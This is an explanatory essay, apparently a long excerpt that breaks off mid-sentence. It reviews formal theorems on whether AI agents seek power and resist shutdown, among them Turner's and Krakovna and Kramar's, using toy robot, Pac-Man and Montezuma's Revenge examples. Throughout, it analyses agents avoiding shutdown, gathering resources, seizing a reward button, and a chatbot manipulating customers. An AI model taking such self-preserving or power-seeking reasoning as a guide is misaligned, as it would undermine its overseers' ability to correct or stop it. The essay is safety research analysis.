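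He supported this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a very intelligent system can have goals for which survival and resources have no value. He also thought such goals would be common in practice, because nearly every useful job is naturally limited in scope and duration or can easily be made so.

Research is a harder test for the proposal than translation, because it looks like one long, ambitious project. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* applies Drexler's approach to research on AI itself. Separate services would each help with certain problems, and human researchers would still have to apply the results and build something new. Somebody could automate the whole process, but the review says this would be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

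Dividing up the work reduces what each system has to gain. Suppose a cure takes ten independent steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success. The whole project then has a chance of about 0.11, so a single agent in charge of it could raise that chance by up to 0.89 with more resources. A service responsible for one step can gain at most 0.2, and its goal covers only that step. The people running the project now stand to gain the rest, so they have a strong reason to want more computers, and they can ask for a larger budget.

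The usual objection is that customers will want more than this. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, says that passivity is in tension with usefulness. A screwdriver stops turning when you put it down, so you can't leave it to finish the shelves. A commenter on Arbital's page about task-directed AI had raised a similar problem with systems that wait for human orders. People would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision, and any AI advisers they needed for those decisions would require human decisions too. The commenter thought the effort required could grow exponentially.

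Grace sees economic pressure both toward and away from agents. An agent can work out the strategy for its user and keep the final objective in view at every step, unlike a tool that handles one part of the job. But employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also argues that a person with good tools may do nearly as well as an agent on large, one-off tasks such as major scientific problems, where the time it takes to pick up the tool hardly matters. Agents have a clearer advantage in work that requires quick reactions.

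Drexler's case is therefore stronger as a claim about what people could build than as a prediction of what they will build. According to the Slate Star Codex review, he assumed that someone would eventually build a self-improving general agent, and accepted that this could go very badly. He hoped that by then people would have a wide range of AI services to help them protect themselves.

Bounding a task also offers the least protection when the job is long. A customer may want an AI to manage a shop for ten years, which would be a bounded task in Drexler's sense because it concerns one shop and has an end date. But throughout those ten years, the AI could put more money to use and would lose sales if it were shut down.

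## 2015 to 2021: theorems about most reward functions

Before 2015, the case for instrumental convergence consisted of examples and informal reasoning. Two groups of researchers then tried to prove parts of it. To do so, they had to state exactly what they assumed about the agent, its surroundings and its goals, which makes it easier to check whether a myopic or capped goal fits those assumptions. Such proofs can't establish what real AI systems want.

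### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

In the first attempt, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked whether an agent would leave alone a part of the world that it doesn't care about, such as the part where people live. MIRI announced their paper in November 2015 (*New paper*, 2015).

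Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and allocates resources to the regions from a shared pool. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can consume resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's goal assigns a value to the final state of each region, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total value.

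Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that it values every state of that region equally, and that it can extract resources there without losing any it needs elsewhere. If those resources make a better outcome possible in the other regions than the agent could reach without them, then every optimal plan extracts them. The proof is that a plan that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best outcome available without its resources, and by assumption another plan does better. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. It still extracts the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose inside the region.

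A toy universe made of bits illustrates how an agent changes a region whether or not it cares what is there. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. An agent that wants as many 1s as possible outside region *h*, and is indifferent to *h* itself, will burn all the bits in *h*, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If the agent also wants 1s in *h*, it burns or changes all the 0s there, or all but one.

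Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the Earth resembles *h*. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so a powerful agent that didn't care about people would leave the planet alone only if collecting that energy took more resources than the energy was worth. They expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more resources than taking them by force.

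The theorem may not apply to limited goals, because it requires the extra resources to improve on the best outcome available without them. If an agent wants a million paperclips and can make them without touching *h*, no plan does better, so the theorem implies nothing about *h*. The model contains no uncertainty, so the agent, unlike Bostrom's, has no reason to keep checking its paperclips. The model also has no discount rate. Only the final state counts, however long the agent takes to reach it, so the model doesn't describe impatient agents.

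The theorem describes the best plan for any goal that meets its conditions, but it doesn't show how many goals meet them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that most agents would have a strong incentive to gather resources. That conclusion is fair if more resources would help with nearly every goal, but Omohundro had already claimed that they would. They admit that readers who already find his argument obvious will find their theorems trivial.

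### A robot with an off switch

That model doesn't represent survival well, because the agent is outside the universe it acts on. Turner and colleagues made shutdown a central example in their paper, the final version of which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They also addressed how many goals favor seeking power, which the earlier model had not.

They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The reward function represents the agent's goal.

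Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, Off and On. Off shuts it down permanently. On takes it to a hub, and at the next step it must move to the kitchen, the library or the workshop, where it stays forever. On therefore gives access to three of the four permanent states.

Which action is better depends on the robot's discount rate, written γ. Adding up the discounted rewards for each action, and rescaling both totals by the same factor, gives a simple comparison:

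- Off is worth the reward of shutdown.
- On is worth (1 − γ) times the reward of the hub, plus γ times the highest reward among the three rooms.

When γ is close to 1, the robot values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, so the single step in the hub hardly matters. It should choose Off only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four permanent states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each permanent state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

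We can confirm this by counting. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four permanent states. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, and a room does in the other 18.

### What happens if the robot is short-sighted

As the discount rate falls, the hub's reward counts for more and the rooms' rewards count for less. When the rate is nearly 0, only the next state matters, so the comparison is between shutdown and the hub alone. Each has the higher reward half the time, so the probability that shutdown is best rises to 1/2.

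The rates in between can be calculated if the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hub's reward averages 1/2 and the highest of three rooms' rewards averages 3/4, so On is worth 1/2 + γ/4 on average. Shutdown's reward exceeds a given number *x* between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − *x*. Off is therefore best with probability 1 − (1/2 + γ/4) = 1/2 − γ/4, which is 0.275 at a discount rate of 0.9, 0.375 at 0.5 and 0.475 at 0.1.

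Myopia removes the tendency to avoid shutdown but doesn't create a tendency to seek it. Half of the completely myopic robots still choose On because their reward functions give the hub the higher reward.

How soon the extra options arrive also matters. If the robot could walk straight into any of the three rooms, shutdown would be one of four next states, and even a completely myopic robot would choose it only a quarter of the time. So a short horizon weakens the incentive to seek power only when the benefits of power come after that horizon, and even a myopic AI system might have a use for a password that it can copy in a second.

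### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues give an exact formula for their measure of power, which averages over a goal distribution. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward of the agent's current state, and *V*(*s*) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy would earn from that state onward, including *R*(*s*). The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over which state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total over future steps into a kind of average per step. Without it, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

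From shutdown, the robot can only collect shutdown's reward forever, so with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. From the hub, it can collect the highest reward of the three rooms, so the hub has a power of 3/4. These figures are the same at every discount rate.

An action seeks more power than another if it leads on average to a state with more power. By this definition, the action On seeks more power than Off even when the robot is completely myopic. But On is then no more likely than Off to be the better choice, so proving that an action seeks power does not prove that most agents should take it.

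For far-sighted agents, the move more likely to be best can also lead to a state with less power. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which the agent can reach only some of the same destinations. The second move is still best with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most goals.

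The formula also measures power using the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest an alternative measure that uses only the policies the agent can come up with. If the robot had discovered only the door to the kitchen, the hub would have a power of 1/2 by this measure, the same as shutdown. The robot would gain power by learning to open the other two doors.

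### How the theorems count goals

The power of a state depends on the distribution of goals, so Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't require choosing a distribution. They counted goals within orbits, where an orbit is the set of goals produced by reshuffling one goal's rewards among the states. On beats Off for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many goals strictly favour On as strictly favour Off.

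The proof pairs each goal that favours Off with one that favours On. In any of the 6 assignments that give shutdown the highest value, swapping the values of shutdown and the kitchen gives the kitchen the highest value, so the robot should choose On. No two of the 6 turn into the same assignment, so the goals that favour Off can't outnumber those that favour On. Another 12 goals favour On because they give the library or the workshop the highest value, which makes the full count 18 to 6. But the definition of "most" only requires that at least as many goals favour On as favour Off. Turner and colleagues left open whether more swaps of this kind always make the tendency stronger.

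Ties matter for capped goals, such as a goal that gives the value 1 to every state that meets some standard and 0 to the rest. If only one of the four permanent states meets the standard, a far-sighted robot should choose On for three of the four possible goals. If two states meet it, three of the six possible goals require On, and either action satisfies the other three equally well. If three states meet it, only one of the four possible goals requires On, and the other three are ties.

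The theorem still holds for capped goals. However easy they are to meet, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutting down. But the easier they are to meet, the more often the two options tie, which leaves the robot with no reason to avoid shutdown. Saying that most goals favour staying on would hide this, because the definition of "most" ignores ties.

### The two main results and the symmetry they need

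The first main result holds for every discount rate. If the futures open to the agent after one action contain a copy of those open to it after another, the first action tends to lead to more power and to be optimal, in the sense of "most" just described. The copy must be exact, so that swapping pairs of states turns each future after Off into a future after On, step by step.

The robot's world fails this test because Off reaches a permanent state after one step, while On takes two. This difference can make Off best more often than On. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the five states after the start have the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in some order. Off is best in 66 of the 120 possible orders. When shutdown and the hub have the two highest rewards, Off is best whichever of the two is higher, because the robot can stay in shutdown but has to leave the hub after one step.

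Adding a brief closing-down state between Off and shutdown restores the symmetry. Swapping that state with the hub, and shutdown with the kitchen, now turns the future after Off into one of the futures after On. Off's count no longer exceeds On's at any discount rate, though the two are equal at a rate of 0.

The second main result avoids the problem of timing by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. A few steps in a hub don't affect that average, so only the agent's possible destinations matter, such as a state where it stays for ever or a cycle that it keeps repeating. If the destinations after On contain a copy of those after Off, and the agent's remaining destinations share no states with either set, then most reward functions favour the destinations after On. The robot's world meets these conditions because shutdown is one permanent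 state and On leads to three others.

Such an agent therefore tends not to settle in any particular state when it could stay in others instead. A robot probably won't stay for ever at the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through on the way to somewhere else. It can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which moving left leads to a ghost and ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of destinations open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

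Exact copies are rare when chance events are irregular. Suppose the robot's doors sometimes malfunction, so choosing a room leads to shutdown one time in a hundred. None of the robot's destinations after On is now an exact copy of shutdown, so the second theorem no longer applies. But a far-sighted robot should still choose Off only when shutdown has the highest reward of the four, so the probability of choosing Off is still 1/4. The symmetry is therefore enough to guarantee the result, but it isn't always necessary.

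Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They are more cautious about the rest of the argument for AI risk. They only conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they have no formal account of when seeking power takes power away from others. They also point out that their agents see the whole state of the world and act optimally, which real systems rarely do. Turner later concluded that the theorems had little practical relevance to real AI systems.

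### When the designers want shutdown

The theorems also apply to whole distributions of goals, because we can swap the states in a distribution as we can in a single goal. Suppose designers build the robot so that shutdown is the best outcome in 99 per cent of cases, with the remaining 1 per cent split equally among the three rooms. Swapping states produces three more distributions, which put the 99 per cent on the kitchen, the library or the workshop instead. On is the best choice more than 99 per cent of the time under these three, so most of the four distributions favour On, as the theorem implies.

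But the designers built a robot from the fourth distribution, and if it is far-sighted, the probability that it will switch itself off is 99 per cent, up from 25 per cent. The count over reshuffled goals has not changed, with 6 of the 24 assignments still favouring shutdown. Anyone who relied on that count would wrongly predict that this robot would probably stay on.

Turner and colleagues stress that their results don't require uncertainty about the reward function, since they hold even for the orbit of a single known goal (the set of goals made by permuting its rewards across states). But someone who knows the goal can work out what the agent should do without counting how many goals in the orbit favor seeking power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* later challenged the inference from such theorems to predictions about artificial agents.

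The count is more informative about accidents. Suppose the designers aim for the kitchen, but a fault in training gives the highest value to one of the other three permanent states at random. Shutdown is one of those three, so the faulty robot will choose On two thirds of the time. This assumes that the faults are random. If the training process punished robots for ignoring the off switch, its faults might give shutdown the highest value far more often.

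### Who decides what counts as a state

An early objection was that the results depend on how we describe the world. If we treat the kitchen, the library and the workshop as a single state called "on", shutdown is one of only two states, and its probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If the robot can shut down in any of nine postures and we count each as a separate state, then 9 of the 12 permanent states are forms of shutdown, and most goals favour Off.

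In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a subtler version, about a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, different actions always lead to different states, and every state has the same power. We can do something similar with the robot if it has three buttons, which open the three doors when it is on and do nothing when it is off. Adding a log that records which button it presses after its first choice creates three versions of shutdown, one for each button, and there are still three rooms. Shutdown is now best with probability 1/2, although only the log has changed.

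Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it, arguing that the agent's design determines what the states are. A program that plays Pac-Man receives a specific input, such as an image of the screen, and sends out specific commands. Once we know these encodings and the rules of the game, we can't choose to split the end of the game into "5 googolplex" different states. Turner agrees that most goals would favour dying at once if the program could tell that many endings apart and choose among them, but in fact it can't.

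This answers the complaint that the model is arbitrary, at least where the agent's input shows it everything that matters about the current state. The result still depends on design, however. Two teams could build robots for the same house with different encodings, and most goals might favour staying on for one robot but not for the other. An AI system's goals may also draw finer or coarser distinctions than its inputs do. For example, a robot's goal may depend only on whether the kitchen is clean, even though its camera produces millions of different images of a clean kitchen.

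### Goals about histories and outputs

The same problem arises if goals concern whole histories instead of single states. Suppose the robot, if it is on, chooses one of the three rooms on each of three evenings. There are three natural ways to define its goals, and drawing a goal at random gives a different answer under each definition.

If the goal gives a value only to where the robot ends up (a room or shutdown), shutdown is best with probability 1/4, as before. If the goal gives a separate value to every possible sequence of rooms, there are 27 sequences for a robot that stays on and one for a robot that shuts down, so shutdown is best with probability 1/28. But if the goal gives values to sequences of button presses, whether or not the buttons do anything, there are 27 sequences after Off and 27 after On, so the probability is 1/2.

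Turner accepted this result. When goals can give any value to any sequence of an agent's own actions, most of them favour no particular kind of behaviour, and an optimal agent with a randomly chosen goal would appear to twitch at random. He argued that realistic goals have more structure, because people usually want AI systems to bring about something in the world and seldom care which commands they send to do it. In the example with the log, a goal that ignores the log gives all three versions of shutdown the same value, so the probability falls back to 1/4.

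He also thought the log was unrealistic because it keeps recording the robot's choices after shutdown, which is why the robot has as many options shut down as it does running. A security camera might record what a robot does, but it can't record the choices of a robot that no longer exists.

Critics replied that adding a blog nobody reads is a tiny change to the world and shouldn't affect whether a capable AI would resist shutdown, yet it completely changes the count. They thought this was a reason to weight each goal by how likely an AI is to have it, perhaps favouring goals that are simple to describe, instead of counting all possible goals equally. Such a weighting would break the symmetry that the theorems rely on. For example, a goal that values a clean kitchen takes few words to describe, but its reshuffled versions may need a long list of which states were swapped.

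The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, since Turner's appeal to realistic goals also gives some goals more weight than others. He was right that a robot with ordinary goals about the house wouldn't care about the log, but his argument relies on a judgement about which goals robots are likely to have, which can't be derived from the theorems.

The way states are described also affects how task-bound goals are counted. If a robot's goal is to clean the kitchen and then switch off, the model needs separate states for "off with a clean kitchen" and "off with a dirty kitchen". The robot has to choose On to reach the clean-kitchen state, so its goal is counted among those that favour avoiding immediate shutdown, even though it will switch itself off when the work is done. We therefore can't infer from a result about the first choice how long an agent would try to keep running.

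A more practical example is a sales chatbot whose state is all the text in the conversation so far, including anything it writes after the customer has closed the window. The customer can't reduce the number of texts it could produce, so no state gives it more power than another. Turner agreed that most goals defined over such texts would give the chatbot no reason to seek power. But its designers won't choose a goal at random. If they reward it for the money customers pay, it might have good reason to manipulate customers.

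## 2021 to 2023: from optimal agents to trained ones

The 2021 theorems are about optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. Nobody knows how to find such a policy for a robot in a real house, and training doesn't reliably produce one. A trained robot has tried only some of the actions open to it, and it can't see everything that matters. It may also pursue something other than reward, because training uses the reward function only to update the network. So even if staying on is best for most reward functions, a trained robot might switch itself off because it never learned to do anything else or because it learned a different goal.

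Turner and colleagues left the extension from optimal policies to learned ones for later work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on agents choosing the best option. A year later, Krakovna and Kramar asked what happens if an agent's goal has to fit its training.

### Decisions that can be redirected

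Turner and Tadepalli reduce the Pac-Man example to three endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. The agent's goal assigns these endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the highest-valued ending dies under the two orders in which death is worth 10 and survives under the other four.

As in the 2021 proof, we can pair goals by swapping values. Each order that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival, one for each fruit, and no two orders share a partner. The argument holds even if the agent doesn't pick the best ending, as long as its choice changes when we swap the values.

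A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its goal, redirects its choices to other outcomes. The theorem requires *n* swaps, each of which turns every goal that makes the agent choose death over survival into one that favours survival. The swapped goals must all be different and must be among the goals under consideration. Then, in every orbit, at least *n* times as many goals favour survival as favour death. This answers the 2021 paper's open question of whether more swaps always make the tendency stronger.

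The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. Suppose a dial has settings 1 to 6, and the agent runs into the ghost only when the dial is at 1. Turning the dial from 1 to any other setting makes the agent avoid the ghost, so this procedure is retargetable too. If the agent ran into the ghost at every setting, the procedure would not be retargetable.

It is easy to overlook the condition that swapped goals must be among those under consideration. If training produces only some goals, we have to check that the swaps turn one of those goals into another, because a swap that turns a plausible goal into an absurd one doesn't count.

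### Satisficers and other imperfect choosers

The theorem covers any procedure that looks only at the expected value of each option. Such a procedure ignores what the options are called, so swapping two options' values also swaps their chances of being the agent's choice. Besides agents that pick the best option, this includes:

- agents that pick the worst option
- noisy choosers, which usually pick good options but sometimes pick poor ones
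- agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them
- satisficers
- quantilizers, if they start from a distribution that makes every option equally likely.

The satisficers are the most relevant to the dispute about bounded goals. Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random from all the options that meet its standard. If the standard is 3, the endings worth 10 and 5 are both acceptable. In two of the six orders, the ghost is worth 0 and the agent always survives. In the other four, the ghost and one of the fruits are acceptable, so the agent survives half the time.

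As the theorem implies, no order makes death more likely than survival. But in four of the six orders the two are equally likely, and such ties don't count under the definition of "most". Averaged over all six, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time, the same as the agent that insists on the best ending, so lowering the standard doesn't make this agent less likely to survive.

But that result depends on the satisficer choosing at random among acceptable options. Suppose it considers the easiest option first and stops at the first acceptable one. If letting the ghost catch him is easiest, Pac-Man dies in four of the six orders. The theorem doesn't apply, because this agent looks at effort as well as value. For a household robot, the easiest acceptable option will often be to switch off. It seems at least as natural for a trained system to stop at the first adequate plan as to choose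 at random among all of them.

The result for quantilizers has a similar limit. Their main protection comes from starting with actions that people trust, and a starting distribution that treats every option alike removes it. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency persists as long as every option that seeks power is at least as likely at the start as every option that avoids it. A starting distribution based on a careful worker's habits would not meet that condition.

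It also matters that these agents choose among outcomes rather than actions. To reach a randomly chosen ending, an agent would usually have to keep Pac-Man alive for a while, whereas an agent that pressed random buttons would soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

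Their longest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room. In these theorems, having power means having more possible endings, so leaving the room counts as gaining power even though it doesn't involve dominating anyone.

The answer depends on what the goal values. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the goal is extremely myopic and values only the first move. At least four times as many such goals favour one of the other four moves as favour climbing down. If climbing down is the only way to avoid death, most of these myopic goals lead to death.

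If goals instead give a value to whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most of them favour leaving the first room. Far more screens are possible outside it, because the player can be in different places with different scores and items. If the deadline were too short for the player to reach the door, none of those screens would be possible, and the tendency would disappear.

People rarely write reward functions that give a separate number to every possible screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider goals that assign a value to each type of item the agent holds at the end. The first room contains only a key. By leaving, the agent can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the key is worth the most, the agent might stay. But swapping the key's value with the value of any of the other three items gives the agent a reason to leave, so at least three times as many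 of these goals favour leaving.

Suppose instead that the goal is capped, so the agent gets 1 for finishing with at least one item and 0 otherwise. The key in the first room is enough, so the agent gains nothing by leaving. The agent in the proof would probably leave anyway, because it chooses at random among equally good final screens, and most of those are outside the room. As with the satisficer, an agent that preferred the easier way of meeting its goal would take the key and stay.

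### What the results for trained agents need

In practice, a learning algorithm has to discover what lies outside the room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never got out, so changing the items' values could not have redirected it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at exploring, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power. They think the only reason it wasn't dangerous to train an agent on a task in 2022 was that such agents couldn't learn the long series of actions needed to resist shutdown.

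Their proof for a learning agent covers a much simpler case, in which the agent chooses among five levers 100 times. It usually pulls the lever that seems best so far but occasionally tries another. If it experiments 20 per cent of the time, the chance that it never tries the best lever is below 0.6 per cent, so it almost always learns to pull that lever. If we move the reward to a different lever, it learns to pull that one instead.

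To apply the argument to a large AI system, we need to assume that training explores widely enough to find the reward wherever designers put it, and that moving the reward changes the system's behaviour to match. The second assumption is plausible if different rewards give the system different internal goals, but Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation. They also don't know how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

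Training can rarely be redirected towards every outcome equally easily, and even moderate differences matter. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of four states, shutdown or one of three rooms, and its designers are equally likely to reward any of them. Training it to shut down always works, because shutting down takes a single action. Training it to go to a room works 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise it learns to shut down.

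Three of the four possible rewards still make the robot more likely to stay on than to shut down, so the theorem holds. But the overall probability that the robot stays on is only 45 per cent, which is three quarters of 60 per cent. Most rewards can therefore favour staying on even when most of the robots would shut down. If training for a room worked less than half the time, the theorem would no longer apply.

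Training could also be easier to direct towards power than the count suggests. Ngo and colleagues argue that when a system behaves well in training to protect an unintended goal, the high reward it earns strengthens that goal.

A useful algorithm must be retargetable to some extent, since customers want robots that can learn to cook as well as clean. But an algorithm that can switch between chores isn't necessarily as easy to redirect towards controlling the household's bank account. There is therefore a much stronger case that such a robot would have some preference to stay on until its chore is done than that it would have wider ambitions.

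### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar consider only training-compatible goals, under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. They divide the states of the world into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't.

In this argument, the rewards of states the agent never visited during training are free to vary. Swapping them turns one goal compatible with training into another, as the theorem about retargetable procedures requires. However, this works only if the swap doesn't change which training actions were best. Suppose the robot could have walked from its training house into an unvisited garage but didn't. If we now give the garage an enormous reward, walking past it was a mistake, so the new goal no longer fits the robot's training behaviour. The argument therefore works best when the agent couldn't have reached the new states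 during training, or when we compare its behaviour only with alternatives that training covered.

Now suppose the robot arrives in a new house with no way back to the old one. It can switch off immediately, or it can enter a hall and then stay forever in one of three rooms. All rewards are zero or more. The robot gets the shutdown reward only once, but it gets a room's reward at every step it spends there.

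At a discount rate of γ, repeated visits to a room are worth γ/(1 − γ) times the room's reward for one step, while the reward for shutdown counts once. At a rate of 0.9, the room's reward counts nine times. A robot that chooses shutdown must therefore value shutdown more than any room. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and a room then makes staying on the better choice.

There are three such swaps, so ignoring ties, at least three quarters of the compatible goals favour staying on. In general, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of states the agent can keep revisiting and for which repeated visits are worth more than one visit to shutdown. With 99 such states, the share is at least 99 per cent.

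The number depends on the agent's patience. The rooms beyond the hall count only if the discount rate is above 0.5, and a room that takes ten steps to reach counts only if the rate is above about 0.82. If no room counts, the result gives no reason to expect the robot to stay on.

### The other assumptions

How often the robot chooses shutdown depends heavily on how the model rewards it. If we draw each reward at random between 0 and 1, set the discount rate at 0.9, and reward shutdown only once, the robot chooses it in only about one in 15,000 cases. In the 2021 model, where the robot continues to collect the shutdown reward while it is off, it chooses shutdown 27.5 per cent of the time. Rewarding shutdown only once leaves out goals that stay satisfied after the robot shuts down, such as having a clean kitchen.

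Requiring rewards of zero or more also favours staying on, because continuing can never lower the total reward. But designers often subtract a small amount at every step so that an agent finishes quickly. If every state in the new house has a reward of −1, the robot loses 1 in total by switching off but loses 1 at every step if it stays on, so it should switch off.

The result also assumes that the agent did not encounter shutdown in training. If the robot had switched off at the end of every day in training, that experience would already limit how it could value the shutdown state, and we could no longer swap that state's reward freely. This exception is important for agents with task-bound goals, which may have learned to stop as part of the task.

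Krakovna and Kramar further assume that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Thorstad argues that such surprises become less likely as training covers more situations. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. When he suggested this strategy to the language model GPT-4o, it said that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive. The reply is decent evidence that GPT-4o understood the game, but weaker evidence about what goal it would have after being trained to play it.

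The assumption of finitely many states and actions is mostly a mathematical convenience. The assumption that training gives the agent a goal at all is more significant, since a system might instead learn habits that don't add up to a goal in a new setting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats Krakovna and Kramar's result as a proof of power-seeking under the result's assumptions, but calls it an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

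### Picking a goal from the compatible set

The most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This makes any two compatible goals equally likely, even if one is far easier to learn. For example, if both are compatible, a goal that values switching off after work most highly is as likely as a much harder-to-learn goal that values standing in a stranger's library forever most highly.

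The assumption also nearly excludes some of the most natural task-bound goals. Suppose the robot cares only about its job in the old house and gives every state in the new house a reward of 0. This goal fits the training record. Swapping rewards among the new states changes nothing because they are all 0, so the robot has no preference between staying on and switching off. But if rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability that every new state gets exactly 0 is zero.

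The model is also a poor test of myopic goals, because it uses a single discount rate for every compatible goal and the result requires that rate to be high. It therefore can't represent a training process that produces some far-sighted agents and many short-sighted ones.

We can estimate the effect of such a mixture with a weighted count of three kinds of goal that all fit the robot's training. For far-sighted goals with no limit on their scope, we use three quarters as the share that favour staying on, the lowest that the result allows. Half of the completely myopic goals favour staying on, because they depend only on the hall and shutdown. The task-bound goals favour staying on while there is work to do in the new house and shutting down once it is done.

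| Far-sighted, myopic and task-bound goals (per cent) | Chance of staying on, job done | Chance of staying on, job unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 10 | 65% | 75% |
| 40, 30, 30 | 45% | 75% |
| 10, 40, 50 | 27.5% | 77.5% |

When the job is done, the conclusion reverses as more weight moves to bounded goals. This would happen even if all far-sighted goals favoured staying on, instead of the lowest share used here, because the figure in the bottom row would rise only to 30 per cent.

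When the job is unfinished, the chance of staying on hardly changes, because the task-bound robots now have a reason to avoid shutdown too. But unlike the far-sighted robots, they avoid it only until the job is done. In the bottom row, half of all the robots would stay on to finish the job and then switch themselves off.

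## 2020 to 2024: what the main author of the theorems withdrew and what he kept

Alex Turner was lead author on the 2021 and 2022 theorems and later became one of their harshest critics. He kept the mathematics but withdrew, in several steps, the inference from a theorem about most reward functions to a prediction about AI systems trained with rewards.

### A first correction

An early version of the work suggested that agents generally seek the states with the most power. Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, noticed a problem with this reading, and Turner explained it in December 2019 in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

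The 2021 paper also shows that the state with the most power can be a detour for most goals. In Shah's example, a student could keep an extra career open by attending trade school before college, but for most career goals the student should go straight to college.

The last theorem also contained a circularity. It linked how much a set of possible futures adds to a state's power with how likely those futures are to be optimal. But Turner had weighted each future's contribution by that same likelihood, so calculating the contribution required already knowing the likelihood. He called the relationship "a bit tautological" and softened his claims. He still held that most far-sighted agents stay alive in Pac-Man, and he hoped to prove something more general. The 2021 paper did so by counting goals within orbits, so this first correction did little lasting damage to the argument.

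### What reward does to a network

The more serious revision came in 2022, when Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent is trying to get. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, the network takes an action, the training program calculates a reward, and the network's internal settings then change by

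step size × reward × the direction that makes the action more likely.

Suppose a robot next to some rubbish has a 50 per cent chance of putting it in the bin. If it does so and earns a reward of 1, then with a suitable step size, its chance of doing the same next time rises to 55 per cent. A reward of 2 would have doubled the step and raised the chance to about 60 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. Widely used algorithms scale the step by how much better the result was than expected, but the principle is similar. The reward controls how strongly training reinforces what the robot just did, and the robot doesn't need to know that rewards exist for this to happen.

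Training strengthens different habits depending on what the network was computing when it acted. The robot was probably recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin, so training strengthens those habits. If it had put the rubbish away because it expected a reward, training would have strengthened its interest in reward. Turner thought this was possible but saw no reason to expect it by default.

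The robot might then discover that its trainer gives rewards by pressing a button. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, and over time it would stop putting rubbish away. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. This part of the argument relies on instrumental convergence, because it assumes that agents with many different goals would protect those goals from change. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, remarked that the robot might well want control of the button to stop other people from changing its goals, which would be power-seeking but not reward-seeking.

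One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking that object and seeking red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make this their main aim.

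Another objection is based on proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the optimal policy. Turner answered that if these proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to take it. The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every possible action, but a robot that did this in a real house would soon destroy itself.

### The step that fails

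The 2021 paper's relevance to AI risk depended on an argument like this:

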